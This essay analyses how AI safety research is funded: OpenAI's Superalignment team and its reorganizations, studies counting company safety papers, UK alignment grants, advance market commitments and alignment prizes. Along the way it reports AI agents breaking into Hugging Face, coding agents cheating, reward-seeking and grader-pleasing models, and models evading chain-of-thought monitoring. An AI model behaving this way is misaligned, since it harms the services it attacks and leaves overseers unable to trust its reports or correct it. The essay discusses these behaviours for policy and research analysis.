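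The promise was vague from the start. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the team received 5% of that amount each year while OpenAI's total doubled annually (a hypothetical rate), the team's share would be about 0.6% by the fourth year, when the total would be eight times as large. OpenAI could have kept its word on this reading and still spent a shrinking share of its computing power on the problem.

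The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

Leike's explanation is commercial, and this is the clearest case so far of a developer starting long-term research and then withholding the resources for it. But office politics also contributed. In November 2023 Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage got worse after that, because nobody left on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning.

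### OpenAI's reasons for combining safety with model development

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work needed a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing. They put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Researchers who work apart from a company's main projects can easily spend years on problems that its models turn out not to have. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research group rather than keep them isolated.

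OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since. In September 2024 it created a Mission Alignment team, which it had disbanded by February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team as seven people whose job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so closing it probably had little effect on how much technical research the company did. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* nevertheless calls the team the successor to Superalignment.

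A more important change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to The Next Web, critics replied that a safety team inside the research group has less independence and less power to delay a product.

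In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but by both accounts senior researchers now handle separate subjects, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Brockman said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (Calcalist, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

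A good argument for this arrangement is that people who build a model may notice its faults earlier and can change its training. Most root-cause fixes also require retraining. But a research group that has to deliver the next model will probably favor safety research that helps with that model. Superalignment was supposed to study systems that did not yet exist, which is the easiest kind of work to postpone.

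OpenAI can spend heavily on safety when it has an urgent reason. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says these measures caused great cost and delay. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run it.

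This 20% has a different base from the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, OpenAI found a large amount of computing power for monitoring, which is a patch, within weeks of an embarrassing incident, whereas two years earlier it had turned down requests from a team looking for a fix. In the same announcement as the monitoring, OpenAI described deeper measures, including better reward models and more training in honesty. It also said it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but gave no figure for that investment.

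### What companies published before August 2024

Published papers are another way to see what companies research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a large public archive of papers, counting a paper from the archive only if its first author worked at one of the companies. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the topic that fitted it best.

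They also considered what a company could gain from each topic through a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or a more useful product. The last column of the table summarizes their analysis.

| Topic | Papers | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | More helpful models and fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Easier hiring and insights for building better models |
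| Robustness to unusual inputs and attacks | 10 | Products that customers can use where mistakes are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence to show regulators and customers |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, since some remedies would make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable products, though some methods are far from ready |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little, as long as existing methods keep working |
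| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Fewer scandals and easier compliance with privacy law |
| Deliberately creating misbehaving models to study | 1 | Little, and possibly more legal risk |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Agents that cooperate better, but unclear blame when they fail |

These results suggest that companies pay for more than patches. The two largest topics, human feedback and interpretability, make up 50 of the 80 papers. Human feedback research concerns how training shapes a model's behavior, and interpretability could help researchers find out why a model misbehaves. Controlling untrustworthy models, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it tries to, is much closer to patching, and Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it.

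Commercial incentives seem to matter more for which root causes companies study. Methods based on human feedback make products more helpful, often quickly. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on methods that were nearly ready and to work less on speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems criticize each other's arguments before a human judge. Interpretability is a partial exception, because companies study it even though its benefits to customers are remote. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this work better than commercial incentives do.

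The legal risk in the table is an unusual reason to avoid research. A company that trains a deceptive model to study it may produce evidence that its products are dangerous. If one of those products later causes an accident, a court might be more likely to find the company negligent than if it had never done the experiment, because the company knew about the danger.

Delaney and colleagues predicted that three topics would progress slowly without outside money: deliberately misbehaving models, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. The prediction about misbehaving models now looks too pessimistic, since Anthropic's 2025 study of cheating and a later study of reward-seeking by OpenAI and Apollo Research both broadly fit this topic. By then, cheating by coding agents had become a problem for paying customers, which may have made this research more attractive.

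### Less research on products in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers research on the risks of products already in use, which Delaney and colleagues left out. The study collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by subject. It divided credit for papers from several institutions according to each institution's share of the authors.

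Company researchers increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and to problems such as misinformation, persuasion and hallucination. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers matched, compared with 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues found four papers on moderation and filtering in the whole collection, even though companies rely heavily on both.

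Strauss and colleagues found many papers on alignment and few on filters, which partly contradicts the idea that companies prefer patches. They blame the neglect of deployed products on commercial incentives, since evidence of harm could hurt sales or help someone suing the company. But they also blame a philosophy in which the model itself is the main danger and unlikely catastrophes are the greatest concern. Many people joined these companies because they shared that concern, so the companies' interest in alignment may come more from their staff than from the market.

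Companies and universities also differed in which problems they studied. Dividing the counts by each group's total number of generative AI papers shows that 1.6% of company papers dealt with hallucinations and other factual or coding errors, compared with 0.8% of university papers. Medical uses accounted for 0.6% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers. A group of behavioral problems that includes flattery, persuasion and addiction accounted for about 0.4% of each group's papers. So the companies published relatively more on the errors that paying customers complain about. These comparisons are rough because they depend on a few keywords and not every matching paper was about safety.

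Neglecting deployed products could also slow root-cause research. A developer may need to see thousands of failed conversations to work out which part of the training caused the failures. OpenAI, for example, released its April 2025 update before discovering how excessively it flattered people. Companies have records of such conversations, but outside researchers mostly don't. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers access to the records, with users' privacy protected, in exchange for some protection from lawsuits.

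### What paper counts miss

Neither study measured money, computing power or staff time, so a paper based on a month's work by two people counts as much as one that took a year and thousands of chips. Delaney and colleagues also warn that companies may keep research secret because publishing it would help competitors or attackers. They expect this to be especially common for robustness research, since publishing a defense can help people defeat it. The same problem applies to filters, so the four papers Strauss and colleagues found are weak evidence of how much companies spend on filters.

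Companies also publish research outside papers. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* carries informal updates, including one on a method for finding the conversations most useful for safety testing. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, while Strauss and colleagues included many research posts, so the two studies measured different things.

Both counts are also old, and much has changed since March 2025. A more useful count would compare a company's spending on filters, monitoring, alignment training and long-term research in the same year. OpenAI's estimate covers only monitoring, and it is a percentage rather than an amount of money.

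### Unsolved problems at OpenAI and Anthropic

Jakub Pachocki, who replaced Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) distinguishes goal alignment, where a model tries to do the task it has been given, from value alignment, where it holds to good principles even when its instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar.

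Customers have a reason to pay for goal alignment, because an agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product. Pachocki calls this work "extremely practically relevant", though he considers value alignment more important in the long term. Customers may not notice that value alignment is missing until something goes badly wrong, so they seem likely to pay for goal alignment sooner.

Pachocki describes two main ways to train models to behave well, and both have weaknesses. Developers can reward good behavior during reinforcement learning, but the model may not behave the same way in situations its training did not cover. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face avoided tricking people but still did other things that violated the spirit of their training. Developers can also use carefully chosen data to give a model good principles, but if they then train it hard enough on difficult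 goals, it may learn to bend those principles to reach them.

Because nobody has a good theory of how models generalize, Pachocki thinks that checking whether a method worked may matter even more than the method itself. OpenAI has mainly done this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The company avoids training that reasoning directly, so that training is less likely to teach models to hide bad intentions in it. But this check is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, have become better at controlling what they write, and can do more without writing anything down.

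The line between patches and root-cause research is less clear for monitoring, because researchers also need it to check whether a fix has worked. If they can no longer trust it, fixes will become even harder to verify.

Pachocki also gives the best technical defense of OpenAI's decision to combine safety with other research. He says alignment has usually progressed along with AI in general. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped create useful assistants, and advances in reasoning models made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. If this continues, companies will pay for some important safety research simply because they want better models. But he warns that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in models' abilities by enough, and he wants voluntary slowdowns and mandatory safety standards.

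He also argues that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular, because the proposed defense against powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument is also convenient for a company that sells powerful AI, although that does not make it wrong.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe hidden misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arguments in an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited,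 rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues based their fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or censored the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. If the judgment is right, Anthropic's models have been safe from this kind of disaster mainly because their capabilities are limited, not because of patches or fixes. Competition works directly against that limit, because every company is trying to sell more capable models.

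### The UK's Alignment Project

Grants, a form of push funding, pay for some of the research that companies might neglect. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences also support the project.

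AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two questions for applicants: how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions that it attempts, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. These roughly correspond to patches and root-cause fixes, and the Alignment Project pays for both.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals, and chose 60. It has described three of the projects in detail.

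- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on Scientist AI, the proposed system without goals of its own. One component will suggest explanations and another will check them, and they will communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Economists including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and information affect AI systems' behavior. They will ask, for example, what happens if a developer makes a system deliberately forget something.
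- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. They hope this will make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

Scientist AI belongs to safety by design, one of the topics that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect. They also mention a separate £59 million British program that aims to build AI with mathematical proofs of its safety. In both cases, public money has funded research that companies have little commercial incentive to do. The training method from Stanford might help companies too, but much of the benefit would go to their competitors. A common fund lets companies share the cost.

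### Grants compared with company spending

The Alignment Project, at £27 million (about $36 million at $1.35 to the pound), is small compared with the companies that support it. OpenAI's contribution is about $7.6 million, or less than two hours of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI also pays for its own alignment research, so this is only part of what it spends on alignment.

The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000 (roughly $610,000). Kahn (2026) reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who spent the most each used at least $7,000 of computing power a day just to run AI agents. At that rate, one person would spend an average grant in about four months of working days. Recipients can also get free computing credits, and some important questions do not need the largest models, which is why Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability well suited to universities.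 But a project that has to train a model like Fable 5 would cost far more than these grants provide.

Other shared funds have also been small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with philanthropists in 2023, and it started with just over $10 million. Schmidt Sciences supports the Alignment Project and also makes its own grants for foundational research.

Private philanthropy has grown substantially. In 2024, Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. It committed $351 million in 2025, and says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Only part of this pays for root-cause research. Even $1 billion would cover only about 16 days of Anthropic's computing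 bill at its second-quarter rate, though much of that computing presumably serves customers.

### Too few people to give the money away

Funding is now large enough that money may no longer be the main limit. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says funders may need years to spend much of the new money because too few people can choose and develop good projects. The organization is not a neutral observer, since it gives career advice and gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. However, Coefficient Giving's recent decisions are consistent with this claim.

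The funder's staff explain in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that many important gaps have attracted no good applications, so they have started looking for people who could lead new projects. This takes much more staff time per dollar than judging applications, and they closed an open call for proposals to make room for it. A researcher with a good but unusual idea may now have fewer places to send it, even though total funding has grown.

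Government programs can also stop unexpectedly. In February 2026 the institute said applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar program was unlikely that year, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Root-cause research may take longer than one grant lasts, and a university team cannot easily keep its staff while it waits to hear about the next one.

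### Payment before anyone knows the answer

Grants work well when nobody can describe the answer in advance. A funder can support economists, mathematicians and computer scientists who approach the same problem differently, and can learn something even when a project fails. Researchers also do not need savings or investors to support them until they succeed.

The drawback is that the funder pays for effort whether or not it leads to a fix. AISI's *Grants* describes another program, the Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project. It normally pays monthly, after the work is done and researchers have reported on agreed milestones. This can stop researchers from taking the money and doing nothing, but a team that completes every planned experiment without finding anything useful presumably still gets paid. That is fair to the researchers, who cannot control what they discover, but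 the funder must guess which of 800 applicants is most likely to succeed.

A grant also does not make a developer use the result. CaMeL's code was public, for example, but a company that adopted the design would have had to sell a less useful agent. Funding more research might reduce that loss of usefulness, but the company would still have to accept whatever remained. Pull funding could instead reward a working result or its adoption, if the funder can specify in advance what the result has to do. Nobody has yet written a test that a funder could rely on for a question such as how to give a model good values that survive further training.

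## Advance market commitments: the pneumococcal vaccine and AI safety

Pull funding, unlike push funding such as a grant, pays only if someone delivers a result. This moves the risk from the funder to the researchers, who lose their own money if they fail.

The simplest kind of pull funding is an inducement prize, which pays whoever meets a target first or best. An advance market commitment (AMC) pays for each unit sold, up to a limit, so it rewards supplying a product in quantity as well as inventing it. Donors first tried this on a large scale with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis.

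### How the vaccine commitment worked

In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it targeted the strains common in rich countries and cost more than poor countries could pay. Also in 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward vaccines for poorer countries. The program started in 2009 under Gavi, an international organization that pays for vaccines in low-income countries.

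1. The World Bank held the donors' payments and backed their pledges, so vaccine makers did not have to trust each government to pay years later.
2. An independent committee checked each vaccine against a published specification.
3. UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, invited makers to commit to supplying a number of doses every year for ten years.
4. Each maker earned a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the target, 200 million doses a year.
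5. The maker received $7.00 for each of its early doses. Half came from the fund as a top-up, and Gavi and the country using the vaccine paid the rest. Once its share of the fund ran out, the maker had to keep supplying doses for no more than $3.50, called the tail price.

Gavi's *1st supply agreements* gives the terms of each contract. In March 2010 the drug company GSK committed to supply 30 million doses a year from 2012. That was 15% of the target, so GSK earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million. This money paid an extra $3.50 a dose for about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million in the contract. If the tail price had stayed at $3.50, GSK would have received $450 million for the early doses and $825 million for the rest, an average of $4.25 a dose. Pfizer signed a contract for the same amount on the same day.

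### Why a company might not build the factory

Suppose a vaccine maker has to spend $600 million on research and a factory, then $2 to produce each dose. To break even on 300 million doses, it needs an average price of $4. But once the factory exists, a buyer can offer $2.50, and the maker will accept because each dose still earns 50 cents more than it costs to produce. At that price, the maker loses $450 million overall. A maker that expects this will not build the factory.

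Economists call this the hold-up problem. Governments are especially likely to cause it because they buy in bulk and face political pressure to cut the price of a vaccine that already exists. An advance market commitment fixes the price before the maker invests. With these invented costs, GSK would make $75 million at its average price of $4.25 per dose, but would lose $150 million at the tail price alone.

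The maker may also doubt that anyone will buy, because poor countries have little money and people who skip a vaccine still benefit when their neighbors take it. The AMC only partly reduced this doubt, since Gavi's standard guarantee covered just 20%, 15% and 10% of a contract's annual doses in its first three years. In 2013 Pfizer agreed to lower its tail price, which reached $3.30 the next year. In return, Gavi guaranteed that price on 80% of the doses due from 2013 to 2015. Pfizer apparently valued the larger guarantee enough to accept a lower price.

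Paying a top-up on every dose would not have been enough to get large factories built. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, point out that a maker without competitors could collect the whole fund from a small factory, only more slowly. At $3.50 a dose, the $1.5 billion fund covers about 429 million doses. A factory producing 30 million doses a year would use up the fund in about 14 years, and one producing 100 million in just over four. The pilot avoided this problem by making each company's share of the fund depend on the capacity it promised.

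### Close and distant targets

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster originally proposed AMCs for diseases, such as malaria, that had no good vaccine. Kremer and his coauthors call such a vaccine a technologically distant target. The pneumococcal vaccine was technologically close, because versions for developing countries were already in late-stage trials.

For a distant target, the main difficulty is getting companies to do the research, and donors know little about which approach might work. For a close target, trials have largely shown what works, and the main difficulty is getting companies to build enough capacity. Donors may then pay too much because they don't know what the product costs to make.

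Products that are far from completion are also harder to specify. A malaria vaccine could meet every requirement and still be useless if scientists had meanwhile wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Asking countries to pay part of the price protects donors from paying for such a vaccine, because countries will not buy one they don't need. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) used a formal model and found that the best design differs markedly depending on how far development has progressed.

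They think distant targets might bring larger benefits, but they expect politicians to prefer close ones. A company with a nearly finished product has a strong reason to lobby for an AMC and for a specification that its rivals cannot meet. A politician may also want a success before leaving office.

### What the $1.5 billion achieved

By 2018 nearly half of the children in eligible countries were getting the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues credit it with reaching more than 150 million children and saving about 700,000 lives, at $83 for each year of healthy life. But these figures measure the effect of the vaccine rather than that of the AMC, and donors might have bought the vaccine without an AMC. The three economists, who helped design the program, acknowledge having no valid comparison group.

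The paper's closest comparison is the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi helped countries buy over a similar period without an AMC. In eligible countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the slower pace, 67 million fewer children would have been immunized. But two vaccines can spread at different speeds for many reasons, and *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, recommends more checks on the estimates. Gavi's final evaluation compared the pneumococcal vaccine with three others and concluded that the AMC probably raised coverage, though demand might have been high anyway because the disease does so much harm.

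There is little sign that the AMC sped up research. *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* credits it with accelerating the vaccine's development and distribution by around five years, but the rotavirus comparison supports only the claim about distribution. Gavi's 2015 evaluation found very little effect on research, because two suitable vaccines were already at an advanced stage when donors chose the disease. The final evaluation reached the same conclusion, although it found that the AMC had encouraged manufacturers to develop multi-dose vials, which lowered costs and made supply easier to increase.

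Critics also object to the price. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, calculates that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, the only suppliers for most of the program. The two companies built only enough capacity for the doses they had contracted to supply, and from 2012 to 2014 shortages delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India joined the program with a tail price of $2.00, below the previous low of $2.90.

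Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50. But they argue that donors should have been willing to overpay, because offering too little might have meant getting no vaccine. They calculate that offering $2.00 from the start would have been better only if the chance of the companies refusing was below 1.5%. This assumes that donors could otherwise have bought a year of healthy life for $1,638. If they could have bought one for $150, the limit rises to about 25%, so the argument depends heavily on how else donors could have used the money.

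### Frontier's carbon removal purchases

Frontier, led by the payments company Stripe, is an advance market commitment for permanently removing carbon dioxide from the air. This technology is much further from a finished product than the pneumococcal vaccine was. Frontier began in 2022 with $925 million from Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. In June 2026, a group of buyers that included Anthropic added $915 million.

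Carbon removal resembles AI safety in that most of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Frontier handles uncertainty differently from Gavi: its experts choose promising suppliers and negotiate a contract with each, without fixing a price per ton or a total quantity in advance. Young companies can get roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million up front, which is closer to push funding. More mature ones get contracts worth $10 million to $50 million that pay on delivery.

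By October 2026 Frontier had contracted to buy about 1.84 million tons for $679 million, or roughly $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, about 5% of the total, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Most of these deliveries came in the preceding 11 months, so supply is growing quickly from a very low base. Frontier warns that some of the rest may never arrive, though under the larger contracts it would not have to pay for undelivered tons.

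Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) says the field has grown from about a dozen companies to hundreds since 2022, though it is hard to know how many would have started anyway. Independent standards for measuring permanent removal also appeared during this period, so a funder may not need a perfect test at the start. Frontier has had to assess more than 500 companies, however, and a similar fund for AI safety would need people who can judge technical projects. Such people are already scarce among grantmakers.

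### Two proposals for AI safety

In the 17 years after the pneumococcal program began, only a handful of advance market commitments followed. A 2026 article from the Center for Global Development attributes this to their high cost, the time they take to design and the lack of institutions to run them. The article lists $10 billion to $12 billion in pull funding that is ready for donors. It covers pandemics, other health problems and climate, but none of it is for AI safety.

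Two ideas for AI safety appeared in 2026, both only in outline. In one, donors would top up the price of safety tools that AI developers buy, such as interpretability software or outside audits. Delaney's *AI safety prizes* suggests the other, a commitment to buy a set number of devices that restrict a data center to running finished models (inference) rather than training new ones. The table compares both ideas with the vaccine and with a general cure for misalignment.

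| | Pneumococcal vaccine | Audit or interpretability tool | Inference-only device | Cure for misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys? | Gavi and eligible countries | AI developers, with help from donors | Data center owners, if a law or agreement requires it | Unclear, since rivals could copy it |
| What quantity? | 200 million doses a year | Perhaps a number of audits or licenses | Enough for the largest data centers | One discovery |
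| What specification? | Safe, effective against the right strains | Finds hidden faults, with few false alarms | Blocks training, allows inference, resists tampering | None that experts agree on |
| Who checks? | The WHO and an independent committee | An independent group with secret test models | Teams that try to defeat it | Nobody can do so reliably yet |

### Topping up the price of safety tools

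The countries that used the vaccine needed help because they were poor, which AI developers are not. GSK earned $225 million from the vaccine fund, and in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in that much in less than two days. A donor who subsidized Anthropic's tools might pay for something the company would have bought anyway.

A better argument for the subsidy is that a startup making interpretability tools has only a few large potential customers, and each can threaten to build its own version. Once the startup has paid for the research, these customers can bargain the price down, just as governments can with a vaccine. An AMC could guarantee a price before the research begins. It could also pay for benefits to people other than the buyer and seller, which customers have little reason to cover.

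The fund would subsidize only a small number of audits. If six developers each released four major models a year, auditing all of them for five years would take 120 audits, and a fund of $100 million could add about $830,000 to the price of each. These numbers are invented, but with so few sales, the donors could examine each audit closely.

The specification could be a test in which an independent group trains some models to have hidden faults, leaves others alone, and asks vendors to tell which are which. The models without faults matter because, as Rosu and Wang found, an AI auditor can learn to manufacture alarming results. The group would have to keep its models secret and replace them often, since a fixed test can make a weak tool look perfect. Even then, faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

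A commitment that specifies the method instead of the result would be a mistake. Delaney warns that interpretability can change direction within a year, and gives the example of sparse autoencoders, a once-popular technique for separating a model's internal activity into recognizable concepts. A donor who had promised to buy better autoencoders might now own a product that is no longer needed.

Asking the buyer to pay part of the price is a weaker safeguard for AI safety than it was for vaccines. A country that buys a vaccine wants it to work, and engineers who buy a debugging tool want it to find bugs. But a developer that pays for an audit may prefer the auditor who finds the fewest problems, so the fund should probably choose the auditor.

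### Buying inference-only devices

Inference-only devices would let rival companies or countries check that none of them was secretly training a more powerful AI model. In Gan's economic model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. The devices would not patch or fix an AI model, but a reliable way to enforce such a rule could give developers more time to look for root causes.

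*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related system in which equipment on a data center's network captures evidence of what its chips are running, and several trusted computers repeat the calculations to check that evidence.

Hardware is easier to buy in advance than an idea. A funder can count devices, name a price and hire people to attack them. Specifying what the device must do is still difficult. For example, reinforcement learning involves running a model many times, so the device would have to distinguish training from ordinary use.

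The harder problem is finding a buyer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that many companies would want ways to verify how others use their chips. For example, customers could confirm that they were getting the model they had paid for. But few data center owners would choose to install a device that stops them from training models unless their rivals had to do the same. Without an agreement to install the devices, nobody would buy them, no top-up would be paid, and manufacturers would lose whatever they had spent on factories. Donors would therefore have to promise to buy the devices themselves. The stockpile would be ready if governments or companies reached an agreement, but might otherwise go unused.

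The technology is also further from ready than the vaccine was. IFP reports that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) says it is still unclear whether manufacturers can make enough equipment to handle a data center's traffic, and recommends first demonstrating an inference-only retrofit. So it may make more sense to start with a prize for a working prototype, then use an AMC to get factories built. Developers would also have to keep improving the devices as people found ways around them, so the contract would need to cover maintenance and replacements.

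### Why a cure for misalignment is harder to buy

An AMC can work for a distant target if people will be able to recognize success. Doctors can tell whether vaccinated children still get malaria, but nobody can yet tell as clearly whether a model has good values or merely behaves well when it expects a grader to reward it. For example, a fund that paid for fewer broken promises might have paid OpenAI when o3 became more inclined to please graders. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and an AMC would need a specification at least as precise.

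A new training method also has no obvious unit to sell. Every child needs separate doses of a vaccine, so a price per dose can repay the cost of research. A training method needs to be discovered only once, and after publication every developer can use it for free. Its inventor could keep it secret and charge for each use, but then fewer models would benefit. A single payment for publishing the method would suit it better.

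### When paying per use rewards patches

An AMC that paid for each use of a safety tool could make root-cause fixes less attractive. If donors paid a small sum for every conversation a monitor checked, the monitor's vendor would earn more when there was more to check, and the developer would get a cheaper patch. This is less of a problem with vaccines because a full course gives lasting protection, while a monitor protects only the conversation it is checking.

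In the original example of the decision rule for patches and fixes, the patch costs the company 10 per generation, and the fix costs 200 but is worth 68 to the company. If donors pay half the cost of the patch, the value of the fix falls to 42. If they instead pay the same 5 per generation for using the fix, its value rises to about 95. The company still won't buy the fix in either case, but the extra money it would need is 158 with the patch subsidy and about 105 with the fix subsidy.

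Donors could also pay in stages. A developer might receive part of the money when its model passes a test with the filters turned off, and the rest only if its next model passes too. This would reward safety measures that survive further training. Testers would need access to the unfiltered model, and the test would have to change between payments.

Neither proposal covers what may be the closest match to the pneumococcal vaccine, an AI agent designed to resist prompt injection. Working designs such as CaMeL and FIDES exist, but companies have been slow to adopt them because the protected agents complete fewer tasks. Donors could top up the price that businesses pay for an agent that resists attacks and still completes a minimum share of ordinary work. Because businesses would still pay part of the price, they would have little reason to buy an agent that was safe but useless. The top-up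 could give developers time to make protected agents more useful, but businesses might switch back to unprotected agents when the money ran out if those were still more useful.

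## Prizes for alignment research

A funder can use a prize to pay for a discovery, such as a new training method, that would be awkward to buy through an advance market commitment, because a prize doesn't require a buyer or a unit to sell. The funder only has to say in advance what will win, or who will decide. Several groups have offered prizes for alignment research since 2017, for sums smaller than one average grant from Britain's Alignment Project.

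### An open call for ideas

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000, donated by Paul Christiano, for new public work that advanced the understanding of AI alignment. Their AI Alignment Prize did not set a particular problem, and they judged the entries. They received more than 40 in two months. In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) raised the total to $15,000 and divided it among six people.

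Scott Garrabrant won first prize for "Goodhart Taxonomy", an essay on the ways pursuing a measure can defeat its purpose. He said the essay had sat one-fifth written for months and would probably have stayed unfinished without the prize. A later paper made the essay's ideas more precise. A reader wrote that the prize had prompted some real effort on alignment because it seemed to show that professional researchers wanted to hear from amateurs, not because of the money.

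Mowshowitz and Slepnev received 37 entries in the second round and paid five winners a total of $15,000. In the third round, they heard from only 12 people and paid two of them a total of $10,000. They paid the most in the fourth round, $20,000, but received only 10 entries. They ended the prize in their last *Announcement* because participation kept falling.

The prize's four rounds cost $60,000 and produced several pieces of work that researchers took seriously, including Alexander Turner's method for discouraging an AI system from causing large side effects. But four of the first six winners already worked at research institutes in the field, so the prize may have paid partly for work they would have done anyway.

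### Getting a model to say what it knows

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, posed the problem of getting a model to report what it has detected. Suppose a model guards a building by predicting what its cameras will show, and a thief feeds one camera a fake picture of an undisturbed room. The model may have detected that the picture is fake, while the people watching have no idea. If they ask whether anything is wrong, they want the model to report the fake picture.

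Ordinary training may not teach this. People reward answers they believe are correct, and two different kinds of model can give such answers. An honest model reports what it knows, while a people-pleasing one predicts what a person would believe and says that. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training doesn't favor the honest model, because both models give the same answers whenever people understand the situation. Their answers differ only when the thief has fooled everyone, which is when honesty matters most. The center calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

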